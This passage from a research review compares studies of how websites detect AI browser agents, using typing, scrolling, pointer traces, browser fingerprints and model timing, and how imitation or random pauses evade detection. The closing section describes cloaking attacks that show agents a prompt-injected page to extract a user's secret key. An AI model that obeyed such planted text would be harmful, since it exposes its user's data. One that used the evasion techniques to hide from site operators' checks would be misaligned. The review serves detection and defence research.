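*r* = 2*p* − 1.

The human value was higher in practically every such pair for the gap between keys (*r* = 1.00) and in 99% of such pairs for hold latency (*r* = 0.98).

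In Wang and colleagues' table, ChatGPT Agent's hold latencies varied more than the students', with a standard deviation of 34 milliseconds compared with 27, although they write that people's varied more than any agent's. The agent was only pressing the keyboard shortcut for pasting. The first key in the shortcut goes down before the second and comes up after it, so the two hold times always differ. A measurement designed for typing can therefore give a misleadingly human value when the visitor isn't typing.

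Manus and Skyvern used the delete key about as often as the students did, so deletions were also less useful for telling agents from people than one might expect. A program that copies out finished text shouldn't have typing mistakes to correct, but these agents deleted text for other reasons. Manus pressed the key to clear a field before filling it in. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, possibly because its model was generating alternative wordings.

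The most important measurement in the combined classifier was whether the visitor pasted anything. That worked well on this site, where visitors entered made-up details. On a real site, many people paste from other documents or let a password manager fill in the whole form, and a detector that relied heavily on pasting would flag some of them.

### Scrolling

When a person scrolls, the page moves more or less continuously. All seven agents moved it in jumps, and the type of jump depended on the information the model received.

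An agent that reads the page's structure can scroll a button into view in a single step. Skyvern and Manus did this most clearly. Their scrolls often had a recorded duration of zero and ended at the same few positions across trials. Skyvern acts through Playwright, which scrolls this way by default. An agent that has to look for the button in successive screenshots scrolls in short bursts instead, as Claude and ChatGPT Agent did. Browser Use showed both patterns.

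Scrolling distinguished people from agents less clearly than typing did. The students generally scrolled for longer than the agents (*r* = 0.67, or about 84% of student-agent pairs) and further (*r* = 0.39, or about 70%), but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students. Three of the agents varied their scrolling distance at least as much as the students did. A site that judged visitors only by how far they scrolled would often be wrong, although the full distribution of distances contains more information than any average.

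### The pointer

A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, and the browser reports the movement to the page as a stream of events. The researchers used these events to calculate the direction of each movement and how sharply it curved. They treated a movement as finished when the visitor clicked or left the pointer still for a quarter of a second.

Each of the agents' clicks consisted of one movement event at the target, followed immediately by a button press and release. The pointer left no path to measure because the automation interface can deliver a click without one. The range of curvature in a visitor's mouse movements was the second most important measurement in the combined classifier, after pasting.

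Kang and colleagues appear to contradict this, but their figures are compatible with jumps. They report that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the mouse by more than 150 pixels on a page with a simple form, and describe this as real movement from one click to the next. They measured the total length of the path, which is the same whether the pointer jumps 150 pixels between two events or travels there smoothly. To tell the two apart, a site would need to look at the points in between, as Wang and colleagues did.

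The two studies' results differ on typing. In the test by Kang and colleagues, ChatGPT entered text one character at a time, and Skyvern filled in fields without pressing a key. In the Davis test, ChatGPT Agent pasted text and Skyvern typed it. The products and versions weren't the same, which may fully explain the difference, since developers decide how an agent enters text and can change it in an update.

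Pointer evidence is also limited because some human visitors don't move a pointer. People on phones tap the screen, and some people who can't use a mouse navigate with the keyboard. A detector would have to recognise these visitors before it could treat a missing pointer path as suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that the students they tested are a narrow group of internet users, and the group probably included few people who can't use a mouse.

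### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The table gives the F1 scores of the three classifiers. For the first column, the researchers trained each classifier on all three tasks. For the other columns, they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. They didn't run this second test on the classifier that uses only browser properties, because those don't depend on what the visitor is doing.

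| Evidence | All tasks seen in training | Forum new | Shopping new | Flight booking new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The classifier scored 0.82 using browser properties, and its errors came from confusing agents with one another, not with people. One cause was that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude shared a fingerprint on the Mac. Atlas ran only on the Mac, while the other two also ran on other systems, so more of the sessions with that fingerprint came from Atlas than from either of the others, and the classifier labelled them all as Atlas. No student had the same fingerprint as an agent, but no student shared a computer with one either. The score rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, when the researchers added people to the test.

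Using behavioural data almost eliminated errors. The score of 0.9994 corresponds to less than one mistake in 1,000 sessions. However, the test included only 56 people, so it is weak evidence of how often a detector would flag a real customer.

Scores on new tasks are more relevant to a website whose pages no researcher has used for training. Classifiers that used only behaviour scored 0.20 to 0.37 lower on these tasks. Many of the measurements depend on the page as well as the visitor. Booking a flight involves many short text fields, while the forum task has a single long one. The task largely determined how many times a field changed, so the number was similar for people and agents. The agents' typing also varied between tasks. Skyvern typed a large share of each short entry but only the last 20 characters of a forum post, and Claude switched to a different method of typing. A classifier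 trained on only two of the tasks will have learned some patterns that don't apply to the third.

Much of the loss may come from confusing one agent with another rather than mistaking agents for people. The agents' pointer jumped to its target in every task, and the students always typed far more slowly than the agents, so those differences should still have separated the two groups. Confusing agents with one another doesn't matter to a site that treats them all alike, but it does to one that wants to admit one company's agent and block another's. The published averages combine both types of error, so it's unclear which was more common.

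Adding browser properties kept the score at 0.93 or higher, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these properties make detection more robust, although they are insufficient alone. That is true within the test, but the conditions were favourable because new tasks were run on the same machines. The classifier could still recognise a familiar computer when the behaviour was unfamiliar. On a public website, both the pages and most visitors' computers would be new to the classifier, and the experiment didn't measure how well it would do in that case.

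### How long identification takes

The researchers also tested how soon a site could reach a decision. They gave the classifiers only the first 5 seconds of behaviour in each session, then the first 10, and so on up to 180, counting from the visitor's first recorded action. The classifier that used only browser properties scored the same throughout, since a page can read them at the start. The classifier that used both browser properties and behaviour stopped improving after roughly one minute, and the one that used behaviour alone stopped after about three.

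A minute is fast enough for some sites. An airline could let a visitor search for flights and decide before taking payment whether to ask for extra verification. But a minute is too slow for a newspaper that wants to stop agents from copying an article, because the agent has the text as soon as the page loads. An agent that only reads also produces few events, so the classifier has much less data than it would for an agent that fills in forms.

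These times come from the test with familiar tasks. More observation might help with a new task, but the held-out scores suggest that the benefit is limited, because those classifiers had behaviour data from whole sessions and still made mistakes.

### What Cloudflare's free controls blocked

Wang and colleagues switched on two free Cloudflare features. One lets a site's owner set rules for particular AI bots, and the other blocks AI crawlers in general. These controls stopped only Manus from completing the tasks.

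Cloudflare did block some requests connected with three of the other agents. These requests carried the names ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User, which Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI give to their bots. For Claude and Comet, the IP addresses showed that the blocked requests came from the companies' servers, not from the browser on the researchers' machine. That browser kept working, and both agents finished their tasks. ChatGPT Agent also finished, even though its browser runs in the cloud.

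In every case, then, the blocked traffic had a name that Cloudflare could look up. The researchers think Cloudflare blocked Manus because it identifies itself. If they are right, the controls stopped an agent that identified itself and admitted others that looked like ordinary browsers, which would give companies little reason to make their agents identify themselves.

The difference between detecting an agent and blocking it matters most for ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests and so should be recognisable without any analysis of its behaviour. Cloudflare may well have recognised it and let it through because the free settings apply to crawlers and not to an assistant acting for a user. Atlas, Browser Use and Skyvern did not identify themselves this way, so the result is better evidence that the free controls didn't recognise them.

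### Why the two studies disagree about browser properties

Browser properties and headers were the strongest single type of evidence in the French test, with an F1 score of 0.931, but browser properties were the weakest in the Davis test, with a score of 0.82. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and note that they studied the browser in more detail. That is probably the main reason, but the machines and the choice of tools also contributed.

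Wang and colleagues collected browser properties with FingerprintJS, a fingerprinting library. The properties they discuss, such as screen size, fonts, processor count and time zone, mostly describe the computer, so two agents on the same computer will usually share them. Each local agent except Skyvern produced about as many different fingerprints as the number of systems it ran on. On Windows, Comet differed from Claude and Browser Use mainly because it reported one additional font.

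Fayolle and colleagues also recorded request headers and browser settings such as camera permissions, which can differ between two agents on one laptop. They scored how well each property characterises each tool by adding up the *V* scores of all the property's values. For the three local agents that used ordinary Chrome (Claude, OpenClaw and the local version of Browser Use), screen size and processor count scored only 0.36 to 0.37, while the permission settings scored 0.77 to 0.80. So the French team also found that properties of the machine were poor at distinguishing local agents, but they got a better overall result because they had other properties to use.

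In the French test, people and local agents shared two laptops, so hardware differences were less help in telling them apart. In the California test, students used their own computers, which made it easy to tell people from agents. The agents shared a few machines, which made it hard to tell one agent from another.

The scores also average over different sets of tools. The French list included Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer, which the automation property reveals, and several tools with unusual configurations. These tools are easy to detect, so they raise the average. Five of the seven agents in the Davis test were local and used Chromium-based browsers. A test made up mostly of such agents would be difficult for any detection method based on the browser.

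The results are therefore compatible. The computer's properties are of little use for identifying which local agent is using it, but the way an agent configures the browser can identify it. An extension in the user's normal browser may be less likely to be identified this way, because it has less need to change the configuration than a tool that starts its own browser.

### Agents that don't yet try to hide

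Wang and colleagues think their classifier did well partly because the agents weren't trying to avoid it. Most fingerprints matched the machine or server that the agent ran on; the exception was Skyvern's altered screen size and time zone. The developers seem to have designed the typing and pointer behaviour to enter text quickly, not to imitate a person.

The researchers say agents will probably get better at imitating people, and they expect some of their 50 measurements to become less useful. They suggest looking for finer differences in behaviour. A fingerprint can also change when a company updates its product, even if the company isn't trying to hide the agent. Most of the commercial agents stayed stable during the study, but ChatGPT Agent produced seven different browser fingerprints, probably because OpenAI was changing the underlying system.

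In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) later found some support for the prediction about imitation. The released *FP-Agent* classifier still flagged agents with default input but accepted agents that imitated human behaviour. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to agents as their makers shipped them in early 2026, and a site can't assume they hold for an operator determined to stay hidden.

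## Whether imitating human movement hides an agent: the Technical University of Munich test

None of the agents in the Davis test tried to move like a person. In a July 2026 paper, Choudhary and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, tested some that did. Their detector caught every agent, even those that replayed pointer movements recorded from real people. It relied on traces from the automation interface rather than the pointer's path, so the result may not apply to agents that deliver their input in another way.

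Two of the six authors work for Kontext, a Munich company whose product controls what AI agents can access and do. Kontext stands to gain if websites treat agents as a separate category, which the paper argues they should.

### People, agents and simulated bots

The researchers took more than 14,000 human sessions from Capycap's *CaptchaSolve30k*, a public collection of mouse recordings from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles. For the agent data, they recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove Chrome through Playwright. The ten agent tasks included filling in a form, logging in, following links on Wikipedia and dragging an item across a page.

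The researchers generated the measurements for the 5,000 bot samples from statistical distributions rather than recording visits. The distributions were meant to represent three kinds of bot: one that never interacts with the page, one that follows a crude script, and one that tries to look human.

The researchers described each session with 17 numerical measurements of pointer movement, clicks, typing, scrolling and timing, plus seven yes-or-no checks, such as whether the session had any keyboard events.

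### Two labels or three

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) notes that research on bot detection usually uses two labels, human and bot. The table gives the full results for the two-label detectors mentioned earlier, which Choudhary and colleagues tested on agents. Each detector scored a session from 0 (human) to 1 (bot), with 0.5 as the cutoff.

| Detector trained on people and bots | Agents labelled human | Average score for agents |
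|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT, a transformer for tabular data | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost | 0.0% | 0.90 |

The researchers then added "agent" as a third label and included agent sessions in the training data, using 1,025 sessions of each class. They trained three types of model ten times each, with a different random selection of sessions each time. In all 30 runs, the model identified every agent in the test data and never labeled a person or a bot as an agent.

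Choudhary and colleagues call the original gap architectural, because a detector with two labels has no place for a third kind of visitor. But only the three-label detectors had trained on agents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra label from that of the extra examples. They acknowledge in a footnote that a two-label detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way. A site using such a detector could keep agents out, but couldn't treat them differently from other bots.

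The size of the gap also depends on the simulated bots, because the detectors learned from them what a bot looks like. The researchers disagree, on the grounds that both the people and the agents were real. But if the bot data had included real scripted browsers running on Playwright, the detectors might have recognised the agents by their resemblance to those browsers. The 39.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a commercial product would miss.

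The choice of labels matters most to sites that want some automated visitors, such as a shop that welcomes agents buying for customers but not scripts that reserve its whole stock. Google Cloud is building risk models that divide traffic into "agentic" and "non-agentic". Xu and Li (2026) add in *Proof-of-Agentness* that scripts posing as agents could flood a service open to agents, because a script can send junk submissions at almost no cost, whereas running an agent's model costs money.

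### Five levels of imitation

Choudhary and colleagues next tested whether imitation would hide an agent from the three-label detectors. They compared five levels:

- the unmodified agent;
- movements and delays produced by hand-written rules;
- pointer paths generated by a neural network that had learned from human recordings;
- generated paths combined with human-like timing;
- replayed recordings of real people's pointer movements.

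The detectors caught every agent at every level. The researchers report 22,990 correct predictions out of 22,990, but this overstates the amount of evidence because they scored the same 2,299 sessions with ten trained versions of the detector. Of those sessions, 1,025 came from the unmodified agent, and most of these would have been in each version's training data.

That leaves 1,274 sessions with some form of imitation, including 524 with replayed movement. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the French study, no misses in 524 independent sessions would put the true miss rate below about 0.6%. This is still a strong result within the experiment, because the detectors had trained only on unmodified agents and the researchers had kept the human recordings used for replay out of the training data.

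### What gave the agents away

As in the Davis test, the automation interface could send a click without the stream of movement events a mouse produces. Imitating human movement changed the pointer's path and timing, but the interface still determined which events reached the page with each action.

Scrolling also lacked some of the expected events. Turning a mouse wheel produces wheel events as the page moves, but Playwright scrolled the page without them. None of the 1,025 unmodified agent sessions contained measurable wheel activity.

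This weakens the researchers' criticism of XGBoost. They call its success with two labels brittle, but the three-label detectors relied on much the same gaps in the data, which the paper calls structural in that case.

To find out how few measurements a site would need, the researchers trained a detector on each of the 9,401 combinations of one to five of the 17 measurements. Four of the 136 possible pairs caught every agent at all five levels. With the best of these pairs, 99.4% of the sessions flagged as agents were agents, on test data in which agents made up a third of the sessions. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the other visitors. If agents made up only 1% of traffic, about 77% of the sessions it flagged would be agents.

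In a separate search, the researchers started with all 17 measurements and removed them one at a time. The last two were how often pointer-movement events arrived and how much click length varied. Together, these caught every agent without a false alarm but were worse at telling people from bots. With only the rate of movement events, the detector caught just 70% of the unmodified agents.

Two measurements may not have been enough by themselves. According to the paper's description of the method, every combination also included the seven yes-or-no checks, but elsewhere the paper describes a detector in the same search as trained on a single column of data. If the checks were included, the detector could also have used the presence of keyboard events, which people solving a mouse puzzle would never produce.

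The researchers designed four of the measurements to capture how an agent waits for its model and then acts in a burst. The elimination removed all four by its tenth step, and this did not cause the detector to miss any agents. These measurements could hardly have helped at the highest level of imitation, because those sessions ran actions prepared in advance and involved no waiting for a model.

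An eliminated measurement can still be informative, though, because the process removes anything that the remaining measurements already cover. In this experiment, the interface's traces were enough to identify the agents.

### Telling agents from scripted browsers

If agents can be detected by the interface they use, a scripted browser using the same interface should look much like an agent. The Munich experiment couldn't test this because its bots were simulated. A real Playwright script might well have been labeled "agent", and the third label would then fail to separate agents from scripted bots.

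Xu and Li had twelve people, six configurations of real bots and three agents complete the same three shopping tasks on a test site. Some of the bots ran on the same tools as the agents and had identical TLS fingerprints. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third, using different human participants for training and testing.

Across the three tasks, the test data contained 24 visits by humans, 360 by bots (scripted browsers) and 216 by agents. All four classifiers separated human from automated visits without error, but three confused some bots and agents. One labelled 46 bot visits as agents, another labelled 47, and XGBoost labelled seven agent visits as bots. The fourth, a random forest, made no mistakes. Separating agents from bots was therefore possible, but harder than separating humans from either.

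Agents typically waited 3.2 seconds between requests, compared with 0.4 seconds for bots and 0.6 for people. Adding timing measurements to the classifiers raised their average F1 scores by 6.2 to 8.1 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues could ignore waiting time, but it may help to tell two visitors apart when they use the same interface. Xu and Li nevertheless consider request timings unreliable indicators because a script can easily alter them.

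They also tried asking visitors to prove that a language model was taking part, in effect a CAPTCHA for agents. The visitor reads a generated report of several hundred words and answers a question about it. Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, while two simple text-processing scripts got 21 and 4 out of 100. The challenges used an average of 1,647 tokens each. A correct answer shows only that a model took part at that moment. Xu and Li point out that an operator could use a model to pass the challenge and a script for everything after it.

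### Puzzle solvers as a stand-in for web users

The most serious problem with the Munich result is the human data. The people played short puzzle games while the agent did ordinary web tasks, so a detector might learn to recognise the activity rather than the visitor. Choudhary and colleagues were aware of this risk, since any session with typing had to come from an agent or a bot.

To check whether detection depended on the task, the researchers removed the measurements most closely tied to it, such as typing speed, scrolling and the gaps between actions, and kept nine measurements of pointer movement, clicks and the timing of events. The detectors still caught every agent at all five levels. The average F1 score across the three classes fell by about one percentage point, because people and bots became slightly harder to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the agents' traces don't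 depend on the task.

The check rules out the most obvious explanations, but the nine remaining measurements still depended on the task. One of them, the rate of pointer-movement events, was also among the last two left in the elimination. In one of Capycap's games, the player draws paths with the mouse to guide sheep into a pen. In another, the player steers through gaps without touching the walls. Both require almost constant movement, whereas someone reading an article may not touch the mouse for a minute. The difference in event rates between puzzle solvers and agents is therefore probably larger than it would be on a news site.

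The two groups' data also came from different recording systems. Capycap sampled pointer positions at a fixed rate of 240 times a second and stored them on a grid of 200 by 200 units. The Munich team converted these samples into a stream of events, but for the agent they recorded the events the browser produced. The conversion could explain some of the difference in event rates, and removing task-related measurements wouldn't reveal this.

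Scrolling shows how such a difference can arise. The puzzles involved no scrolling, so neither people nor agents used a wheel. But the paper gives the variation in scrolling speed as zero for people and as missing for agents, and the detector received a separate marker for missing values. It could have used that marker to tell the two groups apart. The task check removed this measurement.

Two other studies support the finding that unmodified agents differ from people, making the evidence for it much stronger than the Munich data alone. Wang and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same tasks on the same site, and all seven agents lacked a natural pointer path. Xu and Li also used matching tasks, but with only four people in the test group. Neither study tested agents with replayed human movement, so the finding that imitation made no difference depends mainly on the comparison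 with puzzle solvers.

### Agents that use other interfaces

The experiment used one agent, Claude, and one interface, Playwright. Using a single model may not matter much if the traces come from the interface. Playwright is a sensible choice because many agents depend on it or on closely related software. Choudhary and colleagues expect similar results for other tools that share Chrome's control channel, but they call this a prediction to be tested because they know of no study that has compared the events these tools produce.

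The evidence from phones is less favourable to detectors. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, found that imitation reduced some checks based on a single measurement to nearly chance accuracy, although trained detectors still caught most of the agents. This doesn't contradict the Munich result, because touchscreens and mice produce different events, but it suggests that the result may not apply everywhere software acts for a person.

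Choudhary and colleagues tested only input that passed through the automation interface. They write that agents that produce input outside that interface would probably evade the detector.

Nilforushan and colleagues found in November 2026 that an agent remained detectable when they changed only its browser or only its behaviour. Changing both got it past every check in their benchmark, although the timing between its actions still differed from a person's. The Munich detectors did not need the pauses between actions because traces left by the interface already identified the agent. For a site facing an agent without those traces, the pauses may be among the few behavioural signals left.

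## Recognising which agent or which model is visiting

The Munich detectors put every agent in a single class, which doesn't help a site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others. Kang and colleagues identified which of six agents was visiting. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tried to identify the language model behind the agent, which is a separate question because one agent can often run on several models. Both teams got high scores under fixed conditions, but the scores for identifying models fell to about chance when the software around the model changed.

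### Six agents on seven pages

Kang and colleagues sent AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern through the same seven pages 30 times each. They told the agents to open the pages in order, do whatever seemed natural on each one, and move on. Thirty people each did the same once. With the 90 crawler sessions described earlier, that made 300 visits. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so any differences between them should come from the agents' software. The other three used their makers' models.

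The researchers built the pages around five scenarios meant to bring out differences in how visitors perceive a page and respond to it. Three were versions of the same newsletter form, with confusing details meant to show how long visitors hesitated, such as a button whose label didn't match its name in the page's code. A person sees only the label, whereas an agent that reads the page's structure may read both. Another scenario combined scrolling with a panel that opened on a click. The page with the hidden button tested whether a visitor would rest the pointer in the right place.

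In the last scenario, the page responded to a click only after a delay. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped it in all 30 runs. The researchers think these four agents plan the whole visit at the start and tend to drop the final item, while AutoGen and Browser Use decide one step at a time.

The classifier used four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, the TLS and connection data, the request headers, and behaviour on the page. The table gives its F1 scores. The last column averages the published scores for the six agents and the people, excluding the crawlers.

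| Evidence | All ten kinds of visitor | Agents and people only |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| TLS and connection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Headers | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Behaviour | – | 1.00 |
| All four | – | 1.00 |

Crawlers are easy to recognise from their connections, so they raise the averages for the network evidence. The researchers left the crawlers out of the two tests that used behaviour.

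### Why similar connections hide different behaviour

Most of the errors the classifier made with network evidence involved Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections and headers were almost identical. It recognised no Gemini visits from either kind of evidence, and its F1 scores for Claude and ChatGPT were between 0.44 and 0.56.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the three agents share some infrastructure. That infrastructure may have been the researchers' own. The version of Claude they tested is a tool for developers, who supply the browser themselves, and Google offers Gemini's computer use to developers in much the same way. If the researchers ran all three agents in similar browsers, the agents would have similar fingerprints. In the French test, ChatGPT Agent used OpenAI's cloud browser and had a unique TLS fingerprint.

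Behaviour on the page depends more on the model and the software that carries out its choices than on the browser. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all worked from screenshots and typed their text, but they differed slightly in how many keys they pressed and how far they moved the pointer. Claude and ChatGPT each behaved nearly the same way in every run, so even small differences separated them. Browser Use varied most from run to run, perhaps because its model made different choices each time.

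Request timing distinguished agents from each other better than from people. The F1 score was 0.95 for ChatGPT and 0.54 for people, the lowest of any group. The gaps between ChatGPT's requests varied most, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds. AutoGen had the longest gaps between page events, apparently because it calls its model before every action.

### What the 100% accuracy depends on

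The classifier with the perfect score is a collection of 200 randomised trees, although the paper's abstract calls it a decision tree. The researchers tested it 30 times, each time holding back one visit per group and training on the other 29. Behaviour alone was enough for 100%, so the result doesn't show that a classifier needs to combine the four kinds of evidence to classify a complete visit.

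An agent that repeats the same instructions on the same seven pages will often produce a near copy of its earlier runs, so the classifier's task was easier than it would be on an unfamiliar site. In the Davis test, classifiers that used only behaviour did much worse on new tasks. Kang and colleagues ran no comparable test and didn't test a new version of any agent. They expect accuracy to decline as agents change.

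The skipped page may also have helped the classifier. The behavioural measurements recorded which pages a visitor opened, and people had to complete all seven, so the classifier could rule out a person just because the last page was missing. That would not work on another site.

The sample of people was also small, so even with no mistakes in 30 human visits, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. All 30 people used one laptop belonging to the researchers, so the network evidence may have identified the laptop rather than the person. When the researchers removed the measurements most likely to depend on the machine, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the behavioural scores stayed perfect.

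An F1 score of just over 60% after three requests is the more useful result for a site that wants to act early. Guessing among seven groups would give about 14%. A browser can easily send three requests while loading one page, so the site may have this evidence before the visitor has done anything. Headers helped soonest because every request carries them, while some connection data appears only after several. Timing alone stayed near 30% because a few gaps between requests are not enough to estimate a visitor's usual pace.

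Kang and colleagues suggest placing a harmless page in front of protected content to give the classifier time to identify the visitor. An F1 score of 60% is too low to justify turning visitors away. But some of the errors probably came from confusing Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT with each other, which wouldn't matter to a site that refuses all agents.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared 14 models, five commercial and nine open. To isolate the model's influence, they ran all 14 in the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its choices. The paper's "four web environments" are four sets of tasks on two websites. Two sets involve answering questions using Wikipedia, and two involve finding products on Amazon.

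A script inserted into each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and movement between pages, all of which a site's own script could also record. The researchers reduced each session to 41 measurements and trained five types of classifier. XGBoost had the highest average F1 score on all four sets of tasks. The table gives its F1 scores for six of the models and the average for all 14. Guessing at random among the 14 would be right about 7% of the time.

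| Model | Wikipedia, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Wikipedia, FRAMES | Amazon, WebShop | Amazon, DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 96% | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91% | 90% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 78% | 69% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 69% | 66% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 75% | 71% | 59% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 71% | 65% | 45% | 73% |
| Average of all 14 | 79% | 75% | 74% | 73% |

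The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. A few individual scores were higher, but the averages of 73% to 79% are a better guide to how well the method works. Accuracy also depends on the number of candidate models, and averaged about 97% when there were only two.

Grouping the models by family raised the classifier's averages by only one to three percentage points, which suggests that it seldom confused models from the same family. More capable models were not easier to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly and UI-TARS-1.5-7B under 3%, yet UI-TARS was much easier to recognise. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and recognisability was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

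### How much of a session a site needs

The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. The paper's conclusion that the signal is typically recoverable from "few observed events" is a generous reading of these figures, but each key press counts as an event, so typing one search phrase could produce 20 or more. A site could identify many models partway through a shopping session, but seldom on arrival.

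The classifier also did worse on tasks and websites that were not in its training data. When the researchers trained it on one set of tasks and tested it on the other set from the same website, its average score fell to between 41% and 56%. Training on both sets raised it back to between 71% and 81%. When they trained it on one website and tested it on the other, it scored below 30%.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. In a test with six models, classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.83 when trained on the same harness and 0.10 to 0.21 when trained on a different one, where guessing would give 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The harness determines which actions are available and how the software carries them out, so the same model can leave a very different record in another product.

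A site operator could meet these conditions by running the agents on its own pages. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their data in about three days and paid $2,890 for the commercial models. Retraining the classifier on all 14 models took about three seconds. Models for which the operator has no examples are harder to recognise, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is weak there.

### Random delays and standard instructions

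The researchers then added random pauses between an agent's actions. The existing classifier's scores dropped sharply, and longer pauses lowered them further. Retraining the classifier on sessions with pauses largely restored its scores. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it followed links.

Giving every model the same browsing instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models on the WebShop tasks, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. Either change would therefore hide a model only from an operator who hadn't yet collected examples of it, and a delay also makes the user wait longer.

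### Why pauses carry information about the model

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that language models usually generate text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and that each token takes a small amount of computing time. A longer answer therefore takes longer. *Time Will Tell* (2024) found a strong correlation between a model's running time and the number of tokens it generated. An agent's pause before an action is then roughly

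pause ≈ *p* + *n* × *g*,

where *p* is the time needed to process the page and exchange data, *n* is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, and *g* is the time per token.

Both *n* and *g* differ between models. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the encrypted replies of ten open models. The typical gap between pieces of a reply ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds. If each piece holds one token, a 200-token decision would take 3.8 seconds with the fastest model and 10.4 seconds with the slowest.

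A fast model that writes 500 tokens would take 9.5 seconds, almost as long as the slow model, so a single pause can't identify a model. A classifier needs data on how pauses vary and whether they depend on the type of action. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier relied most on these kinds of measurement.

Pouryousef and colleagues identified the correct model 66.5% of the time from timing alone, compared with 10% by chance. They observed network traffic between the user and the model, which a website cannot see. A website can observe only the resulting pauses, which also include delays added by the harness and the browser.

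Timing also depends on how a provider runs the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models on two inference engines, the software that serves a model's output, then trained classifiers on one engine and tested them on the other. With timing alone, the classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.85, compared with about 0.93 when the training data included both engines. With only the content of the actions, they scored 0.70 to 0.73. So the timing patterns mostly carried over, and the agents' choices were informative even without them. The researchers didn't vary the hardware or the location of the servers, and a commercial provider could still change a model's apparent pace by moving it to faster machines.

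### Why the Munich detectors didn't need timing

Choudhary and colleagues could drop every measurement designed to capture an agent's pauses without missing any agents. Their result concerns detecting whether a visitor is an agent, so timing can still be important for recognising which model the agent uses.

A measurement helps a classifier only if it differs between the groups the classifier has to separate. In Munich, traces of the automation interface already separated agents from people, so the detector could ignore the pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied only agents, all using the same interface through the same harness. Traces common to all the agents can't distinguish one model from another, so a classifier has to use the pauses and the choice of actions.

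The Munich experiment used only Claude, so it could not test whether models can be told apart. Lugoloobi and colleagues included no people and assumed that the site had already identified its visitor as an agent. A site could use the first method to detect agents and the second to identify the model, but neither study tested this combination. Any person wrongly flagged in the first step would be treated as an agent in the second.

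### Pages that treat agents differently

Anyone who controls a page can use these signals, including someone who wants to attack the agent's user. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, describes a site that shows people a harmless page and agents a different one. Fraudulent sites have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show search engines and security scanners an innocent page while showing victims the real one.

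The version of the page served to agents can contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as instructions from its user. An agent may have access to the user's files or accounts, so following this text can expose private data. If the user later opens the same address to check, they see the harmless version.

Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website using Cursor, a programming assistant, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The site requested a secret key stored on the user's machine, and the attack succeeded with all three models. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work, because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts. Cursor is also not mainly a browser agent, and all three models date from 2025.

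Knowing the model could make such an attack more effective, because models differ in which planted instructions they follow. An attacker could choose text known to work on the visiting model and show it only to that model. A security team that checked the page with another model would not see the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues also warn that a hostile page could lead a particular model to generate far more text than its task requires, at the user's expense. They didn't carry out any of these attacks.

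An attacker can tolerate more errors than a shop can, because showing an agent the wrong text may do the attacker no harm. An average score of 75% could therefore be too low for deciding whom to admit but still useful for an attack. The agent must stay long enough to be recognised, though, since the score after 10 events was only 0.27. A page aimed at agents in general doesn't have that limitation, because some agents identify themselves in their first request.

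Treating automated visitors differently isn't always hostile. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares web crawlers with human browsing, cites earlier research that found that common automation tools such as Selenium change what websites serve. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* uses tailored content to defend against agents that try to break into computer systems. Its techniques, which include misleading information and decoys, protected all 11 practice machines on which the researchers tested them. An agent that encounters such content by mistake could give its user wrong information without either noticing.

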